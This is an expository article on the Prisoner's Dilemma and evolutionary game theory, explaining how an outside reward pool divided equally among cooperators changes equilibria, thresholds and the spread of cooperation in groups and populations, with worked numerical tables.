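# Sharing a Reward Among Cooperators in the Prisoner's Dilemma

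## What is the dilemma, and how does cooperation spread or die out in a population?

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. Biologists, economists and philosophers use the game as a standard model of situations in which self-interest undermines a common benefit, and much of the research on it is about when cooperation can survive. One remedy is to reward cooperators, for example by having an outside body set aside a fixed sum for all cooperators to divide equally.

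The name comes from a story about two robbery suspects in separate cells whom a prosecutor offers the same deal. If one confesses and the other stays silent, the one who confesses goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both get early parole, and if both stay silent, both get token sentences on a firearms charge. Staying silent counts as cooperation (with the accomplice, not the police) and confessing as defection. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), the game is usually credited to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation, who had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row in early 1950. The colleagues did not always defect, but the mathematician John Nash pointed out to Flood and Dresher that this does not show that defection would be irrational in a single play. The mathematician Albert Tucker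 added the prison story to make the idea accessible to psychologists.

### Why defection pays

Game theorists label the four possible payoffs by their initials. T, the temptation, goes to a defector whose partner cooperates. Two cooperators get R each, two defectors get P each, and S, the sucker's payoff, goes to a cooperator whose partner defects. The game is a Prisoner's Dilemma if T > R > P > S. (R stands for "reward" and P for "punishment", but these are only names for the results of mutual cooperation and mutual defection. Nobody is handing out prizes or fines yet.)

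The simplest example is the donation game. A cooperator pays a cost c to give the partner a benefit b, with b greater than c, and a defector pays nothing and gives nothing. With b = 3 and c = 1, a player's own payoffs are:

| Own move | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | R = b − c = 2 | S = −c = −1 |
| Defect | T = b = 3 | P = 0 |

If the partner cooperates, defecting earns 3 instead of 2. If the partner defects, defecting earns 0 instead of −1. Defection is the better reply either way, so a player does not need to guess what the partner will do. The gain from defecting is the same in both cases because it equals the cost c that the defector avoids. This property is usually called "equal gains from switching" (Hauert and McAvoy, 2024, *Frequency-dependent returns in nonlinear public goods games*). Other Prisoner's Dilemmas lack it. In the example used in *Evolutionary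 game theory* (Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez, 2009), T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, so defecting gains 2 against a cooperator but only 1 against a defector.

Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning an outcome from which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium because either player could raise their payoff from R to T by defecting. If only one player cooperates, that player could raise their payoff from S to P by defecting. In *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, Nash (1950) defined the concept for any finite number of players and proved that at least one equilibrium always exists when each player has finitely many actions and may choose among them at random. Such a random choice, say cooperating with probability 1/3, is called a mixed strategy. An equilibrium need not be good for anyone, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma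 both players would prefer mutual cooperation.

### From pairs to groups

A reward that many people share needs a game with more than two players. Cuesta, Jiménez and colleagues (2007), in *The Shared Reward Dilemma*, build one by letting each of n players play the Prisoner's Dilemma against every other, with one choice of action that applies to all n − 1 partners. If k of the n players cooperate, each cooperator meets k − 1 other cooperators and n − k defectors, and so earns (k − 1)R + (n − k)S. Each defector earns kT + (n − 1 − k)P. For five players and the donation game above, the totals are:

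| Cooperators among the five | Each cooperator earns | Each defector earns | Whole group earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −4 | 3 | 8 |
| 2 | −1 | 6 | 16 |
| 3 | 2 | 9 | 24 |
| 4 | 5 | 12 | 32 |
| 5 | 8 | – | 40 |

Every additional cooperator adds 8 to the group's earnings, but a player always earns 4 more by defecting (12 against 8, 9 against 5, and so on), because a defector saves the cost of four gifts. These pairs compare a defector's payoff in one row with a cooperator's payoff in the row below, since switching to defection also removes one cooperator.

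Experimenters more often use the public goods game. Each of n players can put an amount c into a common pool, the experimenter multiplies the pool by a factor r between 1 and n, and all n players get equal shares whether they contributed or not. With k contributors, a defector earns krc/n, and a contributor earns the same minus c. If five players can each contribute 1 and r = 3, each unit in the pool returns only 0.6 to its contributor, who therefore loses 0.4 by contributing. But if all five contribute, each has a net gain of 2. The review *Evolutionary games on graphs* lists other names for the game, including the free rider problem and the tragedy of the commons.

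Hauert and McAvoy note that one round of the public goods game in a group of n is equivalent to each member playing n − 1 pairwise donation games. For instance, the five-player table above also describes a public goods game in which each contribution is 7 and the multiplier is 15/7. Each contribution adds 15 to the pool, which gives each player 3 and leaves the contributor with a net loss of 4. The equivalence holds only when returns rise linearly with the number of contributors, which Hauert and McAvoy think is the exception in nature. It can also fail when a population's structure keeps some members of a group from meeting in pairs.

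### How a strategy spreads

Nash's definition identifies the outcomes from which nobody would want to depart, but it doesn't explain how players would reach them. Evolutionary game theory, which John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced in the 1970s, supplies one answer. It replaces the reasoning players with a large population of individuals who each have a strategy and don't need to analyse the game. Strategies with higher payoffs become more common. Traulsen and Hauert (2008), in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, describe two interpretations of this growth. In a biological setting, the payoff is reproductive success and offspring inherit the strategy, while in a cultural setting, people copy others who are doing well.

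The usual mathematical form is the replicator equation, which Peter Taylor and Leo Jonker introduced in 1978. Let x be the share of cooperators in the population, f_C the average payoff of a cooperator and f_D the average payoff of a defector. The average payoff over everyone is then x·f_C + (1 − x)·f_D. The equation rests on the assumption that each strategy grows, per head, at a rate equal to its own payoff minus that overall average. For cooperators the subtraction leaves (1 − x)(f_C − f_D), and multiplying by their share x gives

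dx/dt = x(1 − x)(f_C − f_D).

The left side is the rate at which the share of cooperators changes. Its sign depends only on the last bracket, so cooperation spreads when cooperators earn more on average than defectors and shrinks when they earn less. The factor x(1 − x) affects the speed. It is largest when the population is evenly split and zero when everybody does the same thing, because there is then no second strategy to grow.

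In the donation game, a share x of the individuals one meets are cooperators, so everyone receives bx on average. Defectors keep all of it, while cooperators give up c. Hence f_C − f_D = −c, and the equation becomes dx/dt = −cx(1 − x), which is negative for every x between 0 and 1, so cooperation declines from any mixed start. After a time t, the ratio of cooperators to defectors is e^(−ct) times its starting value. With c = 1 and a population that starts with 95% cooperators, their share falls to one half at time 2.9, to 5% at time 5.9 and to 1% at about time 7.5, and it keeps falling towards zero. The unit of time is arbitrary. The share also falls towards zero in a numerical run in *Prisoner's Dilemma on Real Social Networks* (2020), which starts with the same 19 cooperators for every defector.

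The speed of this decline does not depend on the benefit b, because defectors receive as much of the benefit as cooperators do. Cooperation would disappear just as fast if b were 300 instead of 3. The population's average payoff, (b − c)x, also falls, from 1.9 to 0 in the example, even though the strategy that earns more is always the one that grows.

The result holds for any Prisoner's Dilemma, not only the donation game, because f_C − f_D equals −[x(T − R) + (1 − x)(P − S)] and both terms inside the brackets are positive. If groups of n form at random and all members play each other, the disadvantage of cooperating is n − 1 times as large.

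Roca and colleagues state that the replicator equation depends on several assumptions. The population is infinitely large and well-mixed, meaning that any individual is equally likely to meet any other. No new strategies appear by mutation, and growth is proportional to differences in payoff. Cooperation fails under these assumptions. Because people and other organisms do cooperate, Roca and colleagues treat this failure as a reason to relax the assumptions.

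### Where a population settles

A rest point is a value of x at which the population stops changing. In the replicator equation, x = 0 and x = 1 are always rest points, and so is any x at which f_C and f_D are equal. A rest point is stable if the population returns to it after a small disturbance, and unstable if the disturbance grows. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population made up entirely of cooperators is at an unstable rest point, because once a few defectors appear, the population moves toward x = 0.

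Changing the payoffs can produce other patterns. In the Snowdrift game, two drivers are stuck at opposite ends of a snowdrift. Each would prefer that the other shovel, but would rather shovel alone than stay stuck. If the payoffs are 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for cooperating alone, 5 for defecting on a cooperator and 0 for mutual defection, then f_C = 1 + 2x and f_D = 5x, which are equal at x = 1/3. Cooperators earn more than defectors when x is below 1/3 and less when it is above, so the population moves to one third cooperators from either side and stays there. Traulsen and Hauert call this pattern coexistence.

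In the Stag Hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. A hunter earns 6 for hunting the stag together, 1 for hunting it alone, 5 for taking a hare while the other waits for the stag, and 2 if both take hares. Cooperators, who hunt the stag, therefore earn f_C = 1 + 5x on average, and defectors earn f_D = 2 + 3x. These are equal at x = 1/2, but unlike the rest point in Snowdrift, this one is unstable. At 60% cooperators, cooperators earn 4 and defectors 3.8, so cooperation spreads to everyone. At 40% they earn 3 and 3.2, and cooperation dies out. The population is bistable, meaning that it has two stable outcomes and the starting state determines which one it reaches. A temporary push past the halfway mark would therefore be enough to establish cooperation in the Stag Hunt, whereas in Snowdrift the population would drift back to one third once the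 push ended.

Stable rest points are always Nash equilibria, so the two ways of analysing a game are closely related. However, a Nash equilibrium can be unstable. In the Stag Hunt, the evenly split population corresponds to a mixed-strategy Nash equilibrium, but no population would stay near it for long.

### Imitation and chance

Many models, including most computer simulations, track individuals instead of using the replicator equation. Typically, an individual X picks another individual Y, compares their payoffs, and copies Y's strategy with a probability that depends on the difference. If that probability is proportional to the expected gain, a large well-mixed population still follows the replicator equation. Under the "imitate the better" rule, X copies Y whenever Y earns more, however small the difference.

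A common compromise is the Fermi rule, which *Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment* (Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) uses for finite populations. X copies Y with probability 1/(1 + e^(−β(f_Y − f_X))), where f_X and f_Y are their payoffs and β measures how strongly payoffs influence the decision. At β = 1, an individual copies someone who earns 1 more with a probability of 73%, but also copies someone who earns 1 less with a probability of 27%, a mistake that becomes rare as β increases.

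Mistakes give cooperators a chance that the replicator equation rules out, but defectors keep a large advantage unless payoffs hardly matter. The formulas of Nguyen and colleagues can be used to compare how often a single cooperator takes over a population of defectors with how often a single defector takes over a population of cooperators. In a donation game with b = 3, c = 1 and 100 players, the cooperator succeeds about 0.36 times as often as the defector at β = 0.01. At β = 0.1, the defector is about 27,000 times as likely to succeed as the cooperator.

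### Ways out

Researchers have found several ways cooperation can still survive. *Transforming the Dilemma* (Taylor and Nowak, 2007) analyses five: kinship between the players, direct reciprocity (repeated meetings of the same two individuals), indirect reciprocity (through reputation), competition between groups, and spatial or network structure that lets cooperators cluster. Other researchers study how fellow players or an institution can punish defectors and reward cooperators.

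The simplest institutional reward pays every cooperator the same bonus, so the total bill grows with the number of cooperators. Cuesta and colleagues instead study what happens to the dilemma, and to the population, if cooperators alone divide a fixed sum. A lone cooperator would collect all of it, while each member of a large group of cooperators would get only a little. The advantage or disadvantage of cooperating would therefore depend on how many others cooperate, even in the donation game, where it is a constant −c without the reward.

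## How does a shared reward change the Prisoner's Dilemma?

Cuesta and colleagues add the reward to the n-player game described earlier, in which everyone plays against everyone else. After the players have collected their usual payoffs, an outside body divides a fixed sum ρ (the Greek letter rho), the reward pool, equally among the cooperators. If k of the n players cooperated, the totals are

cooperator: (k − 1)R + (n − k)S + ρ/k

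defector: kT + (n − 1 − k)P.

The only new term is ρ/k, the cooperator's share of the pool. The outside body pays out the whole pool even if only one player cooperates, and pays nothing if everyone defects. Two cooperators still earn R from each other, separately from the pool.

In the earlier five-player donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, cooperating costs a player 4, or 1 for each partner. If cooperators split a pool of 15 equally, a lone cooperator collects all 15 and gains 11 compared with defecting. A second cooperator would get 7.5 and gain 3.5, and a third would get 5 and gain 1. But a fourth would get only 3.75, which is less than the cost, so the group stops at three cooperators.

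Cuesta and colleagues call this a new dilemma. The reward attracts cooperators, but each one who joins reduces the others' share, and if there are too many cooperators, defectors do better. Cuesta and colleagues compare this to the Minority game, where players do best on the less crowded side. *Rewarding cooperation in social dilemmas* (Cuesta, Jiménez and colleagues, 2007), a working-paper version of the same study, treats the shrinking share as competition among cooperators for a common resource. Its possible examples include animals that hunt together and host species that give more resources to the symbionts that help them.

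### A shared pool compared with a fixed bonus

Duong, Durbac and Han (2025), in *Cost of institutional incentives for promoting cooperation in 2×2 games*, analyse the simpler alternative, a fixed bonus for every cooperator. The institution raises each cooperator's payoff by an amount θ, which costs it θ/a, where a measures how efficiently it delivers the money. With j cooperators the bill is jθ/a. If nothing is lost in delivery (a = 1), the two schemes compare as follows in the five-player game:

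| Cooperators, including the player | Share of a pool of 15 | Gain from cooperating with the pool | Gain from cooperating with a bonus of 5 | Total cost of the bonuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 11 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 7.5 | 3.5 | 1 | 10 |
| 3 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 15 |
| 4 | 3.75 | −0.25 | 1 | 20 |
| 5 | 3 | −1 | 1 | 25 |

In the donation game, a fixed bonus makes cooperation the better choice for all five players if it is above 4, and for none of them if it is below 4. An institution with only 15 to spend can safely promise five people at most 3 each, which attracts no one, whereas a shared pool of 15 would attract three cooperators.

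If the institution wants all five to cooperate, the pool has no such advantage, because the institution must give each of them at least 4 under either scheme, or 20 in total. A pool of 20 costs 20 even when there is only one cooperator, who then gets five times the cost of cooperating. Bonuses of 4 would cost only 4 with one cooperator, but the bill would grow with each new one. So a shared pool gives the institution a predictable bill and the first cooperators a much stronger incentive, but it overpays them.

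### Two players

With two players, the payoffs are:

| Own move | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | R + ρ/2 | S + ρ |
| Defect | T | P |

Without the pool, a player has two reasons to defect. Defecting on a cooperator gains T − R, and defecting on a defector gains P − S. In *The strategy dynamics of collective systems*, Valencia-Romero and Grogan (2024) divide each gain by the difference between the game's highest and lowest payoffs, and call the results "greed" and "fear", respectively. Greed represents the wish to take advantage of a cooperating partner, and fear represents the worry about being the only one to cooperate.

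The pool reduces these two gains by different amounts. If the partner defects, a cooperator collects the whole pool, so the gain from defecting falls by ρ. If the partner cooperates, the two players split the pool, so the gain falls by ρ/2. Fear therefore disappears once ρ exceeds P − S, and greed disappears once ρ exceeds 2(T − R).

The game the players face with a shared reward depends on which of the two incentives to defect remain, the one against a cooperator and the one against a defector. If both remain, the game is still a Prisoner's Dilemma. In *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, Nowak (2026) distinguishes the other possible games by a player's best reply. In Snowdrift, the best reply is to do the opposite of the partner, and in the Stag Hunt it is to do the same. In the Harmony game, cooperating is best whatever the partner does, so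 there is no dilemma.

Suppose T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. Before any scaling, fear is 1 and greed is 2, so fear disappears at ρ = 1 and greed at ρ = 4. When ρ is below 1, the game is still a Prisoner's Dilemma.

When the pool is between 1 and 4, the game is Snowdrift. With a pool of 2, for example, a player earns 4 by cooperating and 5 by defecting if their partner cooperates, but 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting if their partner defects. It is a Nash equilibrium for one player to cooperate and the other to defect. Each would prefer to be the defector, who earns 5 in this example while the cooperator earns 2.

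When the pool is above 4, the game is Harmony. With a pool of 5, cooperating earns 5.5 instead of 5 if the partner cooperates, and 5 instead of 1 if the partner defects. Barclay, Bliege Bird and colleagues (2021), in *Cooperating to show that you care*, give the example of a fire that threatens a whole village, including one's own house. Helping a neighbour put it out is better than leaving the neighbour to do it, and fighting it alone is better than letting it burn.

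Even in the Harmony game, where both players cooperate, sharing a reward can mean that each would earn more if the other defected. *Evolution of Cooperation in Social Dilemmas on Complex Networks* describes the usual snowdrift story, in which two people who both shovel halve the work, so each benefits from the other's help. In the shared-reward game, a second cooperator also halves the first one's reward. Once the pool exceeds 6 in the example above, the first cooperator loses more from this split than they gain from the partner's cooperation. With a pool of 8, a cooperator earns 7 if the partner cooperates and 8 if the partner defects.

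Other payoffs, such as T = 6, R = 5, P = 4 and S = 0, lead to a different sequence. Greed is 1 and fear is 4, so greed disappears first, at ρ = 2, and fear disappears at ρ = 4. Between those values the game is a Stag Hunt. With a pool of 3, for example, cooperating earns 6.5 instead of 6 if the partner cooperates, but 3 instead of 4 if the partner defects, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria. Above ρ = 4, this game also becomes Harmony.

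A fixed bonus can also produce Snowdrift, the Stag Hunt or Harmony, but at different amounts, because it reduces greed and fear equally. In the first example, the game is Snowdrift only for bonuses between 1 and 2. In a donation game, where greed and fear both equal c, a rising bonus turns the Prisoner's Dilemma directly into Harmony. Jiménez, Lugo and colleagues (2007) note in *Emergence and resilience of cooperation in the spatial Prisoner's Dilemma* that a shared reward produces Snowdrift first, when ρ is between c and 2c. They consider the shared reward interesting only in a population, since with two players it just turns one familiar game into another. But the balance between greed and fear also determines what happens in larger groups.

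### The two thresholds in a larger group

Suppose that a player in a group of n is deciding what to do when k − 1 of the others cooperate and n − k defect. By cooperating, the player gives up T − R with each cooperating partner and P − S with each defecting partner, and becomes the k-th person to share the pool. Cooperating is therefore the better choice if

ρ/k > (k − 1)(T − R) + (n − k)(P − S).

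The left side is the new cooperator's share, and the right side is the cost of cooperating. Setting k = 1 and k = n gives the two most important thresholds.

If everybody else defects, k = 1 and the condition becomes ρ > (n − 1)(P − S). A lone cooperator would collect the whole pool ρ but receive the sucker's payoff S in all n − 1 games. Full defection is therefore an equilibrium as long as ρ ≤ (n − 1)(P − S).

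If everyone cooperates, k = n and each player's share is ρ/n. A player who defected would lose this share but gain T − R against each of the other n − 1 players, so full cooperation is an equilibrium if ρ is at least n(n − 1)(T − R).

This second threshold grows roughly with the square of the group's size. In a larger group, more cooperators share the pool, and each gives up more because each has more partners. In a donation game with c = 1, sustaining full cooperation would take a pool of 90 for ten players and 380 for twenty.

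The steep growth comes partly from the assumption that everyone plays against everyone else. In the earlier five-player public goods game with a multiplier of r = 3, each contributor lost 0.4, so a total reward of 2 would offset the losses of all five. The reward needed for full cooperation in that game is c(n − r), which rises by c with each added player.

Later models often use a per-head budget, g, for this reason. For example, *Replicator-mutator dynamics for public goods games with institutional incentives* (2025) sets the total budget at g times the group size, divides part equally among cooperators, and uses the rest to punish defectors. If the whole budget goes to rewards and everyone contributes, each player gets g, so g would have to be at least 0.4 in the example.

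### Scaled reward and defection ratio

A pool of 40 would be generous in one game and useless in another. Cuesta and colleagues therefore divide the pool by the smallest amount that makes full cooperation an equilibrium:

δ = ρ / [n(n − 1)(T − R)].

Full cooperation is an equilibrium if the scaled reward, δ, is at least 1, regardless of the payoffs and the size of the group.

They also define the defection ratio,

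ζ = (T − R)/(P − S),

which is greed divided by fear. It is 2 in the first two-player example and 1/4 in the second. In a donation game it is always 1.

The threshold for full defection can also be written in terms of δ and ζ. Dividing (n − 1)(P − S) by n(n − 1)(T − R) gives (P − S)/[n(T − R)], which equals 1/(nζ), so full defection is an equilibrium when δ is at most 1/(nζ). For a given group size, δ and ζ replace the five original quantities T, R, P, S and ρ.

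If ζ is greater than 1/n, then as the pool grows, full defection stops being an equilibrium before full cooperation becomes one. For pool sizes in between, neither is an equilibrium, as in Snowdrift. If ζ is less than 1/n, both are equilibria for a range of pool sizes, as in the Stag Hunt. With two players, the threshold is ζ = 1/2, which is why the two examples passed through different games before reaching Harmony.

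The reward pool needed to make full cooperation an equilibrium rises with group size, as does the pool at which full defection stops being one. With T = 6, R = 5, P = 4 and S = 0, both full cooperation and full defection are equilibria for three players when the pool is between 6 and 8. With four players, the two thresholds coincide at 12. With five, full defection stops being an equilibrium at 16, and full cooperation becomes one only at 20.

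The thresholds don't tell the whole story, though, because they leave out the steps in between. For groups of five, the condition above gives these costs and pools:

| Player becomes cooperator number | Cost if T, R, P, S = 5, 3, 1, 0 | Pool that covers it | Cost if T, R, P, S = 6, 5, 4, 0 | Pool that covers it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| 2 | 5 | 10 | 13 | 26 |
| 3 | 6 | 18 | 10 | 30 |
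| 4 | 7 | 28 | 7 | 28 |
| 5 | 8 | 40 | 4 | 20 |

In the first game, players give up more by cooperating as the number of cooperators grows, while each cooperator's share of the reward shrinks. Each additional cooperator therefore requires a larger pool. In the second game, players give up less by cooperating as the number of cooperators grows, and by the fourth cooperator this reduction outweighs the smaller share.

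In the second game, the largest pool is therefore needed partway through the move from all defectors to all cooperators. A pool of 25 would keep five cooperators cooperating, since each would get 5 from the pool and lose 4 by cooperating. But if everyone started as a defector, the same pool would attract only one cooperator, because the second would get 12.5 and lose 13. Players can also choose at random, which adds mixed equilibria. The outcome a large population reaches depends on the stability of the equilibria.

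### Ten players in the donation game

In the donation game, a player gives up the same amount by cooperating however many others cooperate. With ten players and c = 1, that amount is 9, so a player does better by cooperating as long as their share of the reward, ρ/k, is greater than 9.

Cooperation can start with a pool of 9, though at exactly 9 the lone cooperator only breaks even, so a real incentive requires slightly more. A pool of 45 supports five cooperators, and a pool of 90 supports all ten. In these three cases, the scaled reward, ρ/90, equals the fraction of the group that the pool can support (0.1, 0.5 and 1). A larger pool supports another cooperator only when it reaches the next multiple of 9. For example, a pool of 50 still supports only five, who get 10 each, because a sixth would reduce each share to 8.33, below the 9 needed to break even.

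Since defectors receive the others' gifts too, the pool has to refund the entire cost of cooperating to every cooperator. Cuesta and colleagues point out that the equilibria therefore depend on c and ρ but not on b. The pool needed to sustain full cooperation is 90 whether each gift is worth 300 to the recipient or 1.1. Similarly, Jiménez and colleagues find that for a single cooperator to spread on a grid where everyone has four neighbours, each share must exceed 4c, whatever b is.

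The benefit b still determines how much the group gains from cooperation. If b = 3, ten cooperators create a total surplus of 180, not counting the pool. If b = 1.1, they create only 9. The pool need not be a loss to society, since the players receive it, but any cost of delivering it is. If an institution spent a tenth of its budget on administration, it would need 100 to pay out 90, and the 10 spent on administration would exceed the surplus of 9.

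With b = 3 and a pool of 50, the five defectors earn more than the five cooperators, but nobody can gain by switching. Each cooperator gets 12 in gifts from the other four, gives up 9 and receives 10 from the pool, for a total of 13. Each defector gets 15 in gifts from the five cooperators. A cooperator who defected would earn 12, and a defector who cooperated would earn 14.33. There are 252 ways to choose the five cooperators, and each is an equilibrium. Since everyone would rather be one of the five defectors, the players would need some way to settle who takes which role.

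In other games, a shared reward can work without refunding every cooperator's full cost. *Shared rewarding overcomes defection traps in generalized volunteer's dilemmas* (Chen, Gross and Dieckmann, 2013) applies the same rule to a game in which a group obtains a public good only if enough members volunteer. Each volunteer pays c, and if too few volunteer, every member loses a, which is larger than c. A reward pool smaller than c does not change the equilibria, because it does not cover even one volunteer's cost. A pool above c can work even if it is much smaller than the Prisoner's Dilemma would require.

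Suppose a group of ten needs three volunteers, with c = 1 and a = 5. A pool slightly above 2 is enough to attract two volunteers, who each get a little more than 1. A third would get only about 0.67 from the pool but would also prevent a loss of 5, so has good reason to volunteer. A fourth would gain only a share of about 0.5, so the group settles at three.

Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to the lack of such a threshold in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each cooperator adds the same amount to the public benefit. In the example, the three volunteers would continue even if the pool disappeared, because quitting would save each of them 1 but lose them 5. Each of the ten cooperators in the donation game would save 9 by defecting and lose nothing.

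## How large must the reward be for cooperation to spread when everyone can meet everyone?

Ten players with a pool of 50 can settle into five cooperators and five defectors if they work out who takes which role. Strangers in a large population cannot do this. Cuesta and colleagues therefore suppose that groups of n players form at random from an infinite, well-mixed population, and that each group has a pool of ρ. If a share x of the population cooperates, some groups will have a higher share of cooperators than x and others will have none, so the replicator equation uses each strategy's average payoff over all the groups a player might join.

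### What a cooperator can expect from the pool

The simplest way to find a cooperator's average share is to add up what the institution spends. It pays out the pool in every group that has at least one cooperator. A group has none with probability (1 − x)^n, so the average payment per group is ρ[1 − (1 − x)^n]. The average group has nx cooperators. Dividing the payment by this number gives the expected share:

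ρ[1 − (1 − x)^n]/(nx).

Suppose that groups have n = 10 members, 20% of the population cooperates and the pool ρ is 18. About 11% of groups have no cooperator, so the institution pays an average of 16.1 per group, or 8.0 per cooperator. Each would get 9 if every group had exactly two cooperators. A cooperator's reward falls from nearly the whole pool when cooperators are very rare, since each is almost certainly alone in a group, to ρ/n when everyone cooperates.

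The average cost of cooperating is the one given earlier for random groups, (n − 1)[x(T − R) + (1 − x)(P − S)]. At a rest point between 0 and 1, the expected share equals this cost. Dividing both by (n − 1)(P − S), and using the definitions of the scaled reward δ and the defection ratio ζ, gives

(ζ − 1)x + 1 = δζ[1 − (1 − x)^n]/x.

The left side is the payoff a player gives up by cooperating, and the right side is the player's expected share of the reward, both as multiples of what a lone cooperator gives up. Cooperation spreads wherever the right side is larger and declines where it is smaller.

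At x = 0, the cost is 1 and the share is nδζ, so a few cooperators can invade a population of defectors if δ is above 1/(nζ). At x = 1, the cost is ζ and the share is δζ, so full cooperation is stable if δ is above 1. These are the same two thresholds as in a single group, but a population can also settle at an x between 0 and 1.

(In an infinite population, even a tiny share of cooperators grows if they earn more than defectors. In a finite one, a lone cooperator with the same advantage could still disappear by chance.)

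### Why there are at most two rest points in between

Plotted against x, the cost is a straight line from 1 to ζ. The expected share is a curve, and its shape is clearer if one writes the fraction as a sum:

[1 − (1 − x)^n]/x = 1 + (1 − x) + (1 − x)² + … + (1 − x)^(n−1).

Every term after the first falls as x rises, and from the third term on, each falls steeply at first and then levels off. The sum is therefore strictly convex for groups of three or more, so a straight line that crosses its curve at two points lies above the curve between them and below it everywhere else. This means a line can cross the curve at most twice. With two players, the curve is a straight line and there is at most one crossing.

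*Gains from switching and evolutionary stability in multi-player matrix games* (Peña, Lehmann and Nöldeke, 2013) gives a more general rule that leads to the same limit. The rule uses a list of what a player gains by cooperating when none of the others cooperate, when one does, when two do, and so on. The number of rest points between 0 and 1 equals the number of sign changes in this list or is smaller by an even number.

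For example, in the five-player game with T = 6, R = 5, P = 4, S = 0 and a pool of 25, the gains are 9, −0.5, −1.67, −0.75 and 1. They change sign twice, so there can be two rest points, and solving the equation gives about 44% and 83% cooperators. The lower point is stable and the upper one is unstable, so a population that starts below 83% settles at 44%, and one that starts above 83% reaches full cooperation.

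In a single group of five, the same pool attracted only one cooperator. A population with 44% cooperators averages 2.2 per group. The average is higher because players join groups at random and can't arrange to have exactly one cooperator in each. Cooperating gains a player 9 in a group where nobody else cooperates, which makes up for many small losses in other groups.

### Three ranges of the defection ratio

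Which rest points exist depends on ζ. Cuesta and colleagues find three patterns for groups of three or more:

| Defection ratio | Scaled reward | Stable outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| ζ at least 1/2 | below 1/(nζ) | full defection |
| | from 1/(nζ) to 1 | a mixture |
| | above 1 | full cooperation |
| ζ between 1/n and 1/2 | below 1/(nζ) | full defection |
| | from 1/(nζ) to 1 | a mixture |
| | from 1 to δ_c | a mixture or full cooperation, depending on the start |
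| | above δ_c | full cooperation |
| ζ below 1/n | below 1 | full defection |
| | from 1 to 1/(nζ) | full defection or full cooperation, depending on the start |
| | from 1/(nζ) to δ_c | a mixture or full cooperation, depending on the start |
| | above δ_c | full cooperation |

Here δ_c is the critical reward, above which the population reaches full cooperation from any start that includes some cooperators. When ζ is at least 1/2, a reward of δ = 1 is enough. When ζ is lower, the institution needs a larger reward to establish full cooperation, but maintaining it still requires only δ = 1.

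### When cooperation rises smoothly

The donation game, with ζ = 1, belongs to the first range. Its rest-point condition simplifies to x = δ[1 − (1 − x)^n]. For groups of ten with c = 1, this gives:

| Pool | Scaled reward δ | Cooperators in the population |
|---|---|---|
| 9 or less | 0.1 or less | none |
| 10 | 0.11 | 2% |
| 18 | 0.2 | 17% |
| 45 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 72 | 0.8 | 80% |
| 90 | 1 | 100% |

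Except near the lower threshold, the percentage of cooperators is about 100 times δ. The percentage is lower than this when the pool is small because many groups have no cooperators and leave their pool unspent. With a pool of 10, this happens in 79% of groups. The initial percentage of cooperators doesn't affect the outcome, and a pool of 45 leads to 50% cooperators whether 1% or 99% of the population cooperates at first.

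The linear public goods game behaves the same way, since a contributor's net loss doesn't depend on what the others do. *Exploring optimal institutional incentives for public cooperation* (2019) derives the same expression for the share of the pool and compares it with a constant loss of (n − r)c/n. In *First carrot, then stick*, Chen, Sasaki and colleagues (2015) show that this game has a stable mixture only when the budget is between two limits. With five players, c = 1 and a multiplier of 2, contributors appear once the per-head budget exceeds 0.12, and everyone contributes once it reaches 0.6.

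Mutation changes this result only slightly. *Replicator-mutator dynamics for public goods games with institutional incentives* adds two kinds of mutation, errors in copying a strategy and spontaneous switches between strategies. If the institution uses only rewards, there is still a single equilibrium, except at one special combination of parameters. But full defection and full cooperation are no longer resting states, because mutation keeps reintroducing the missing strategy. When the budget is large enough for most of the population to cooperate, more mutation reduces the number of cooperators.

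Other games in the first range differ in how much cooperation a partial reward supports. In very large groups, a quarter of the pool needed for full cooperation (δ = 0.25) supports about 7% cooperators if ζ = 1/4, 25% if ζ = 1, and 37% if ζ = 2. If P is barely above S, so that defecting against a defector gains almost nothing, ζ is very large and the share of cooperators approaches the square root of δ, which is 50% here.

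### When cooperation jumps

To see why the pattern changes at ζ = 1/2, suppose that everyone cooperates, the reward is δ = 1, and 1% of the population switches to defection. Fewer players now split the pool, so a cooperator's expected share rises by about 1%. But cooperators now sometimes meet defectors, which changes the cost of cooperating by about (1/ζ − 1)%. In the donation game this change is zero, so cooperating becomes the better choice and the defectors disappear. At ζ = 1/2 the cost also rises by 1%. At ζ = 1/4 it rises by 3%, so cooperators do worse than defectors and more of them switch to defection.

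The full course of events is easiest to follow in very large groups, where almost every group has a cooperator and the term (1 − x)^n disappears. The rest-point condition becomes a quadratic equation, (1 − ζ)x² − x + δζ = 0, with the solutions

x = [1 ± √(1 − 4ζ(1 − ζ)δ)] / [2(1 − ζ)].

The expression under the square root is negative if δ exceeds 1/[4ζ(1 − ζ)]. There is then no rest point between 0 and 1, and cooperation takes over. This value is δ_c. For ζ = 1/4, it is 4/3, and the solutions are:

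| Scaled reward δ | Stable mixture | Unstable rest point |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 14% | none |
| 1 | 33% | 100% |
| 1.2 | 46% | 88% |
| 1.3 | 56% | 77% |
| 4/3 | 67% | 67% |
| above 4/3 | none | none |

Suppose an institution slowly raises the reward in a population that starts with almost all defectors. Cooperation climbs to one third at δ = 1. Full cooperation would now be sustainable, but the population doesn't reach it because there are too few cooperators. Cooperation keeps rising gradually until δ = 4/3, where two thirds cooperate. At this point the stable mixture and the unstable rest point meet and vanish, and any further increase in the reward takes the population to full cooperation.

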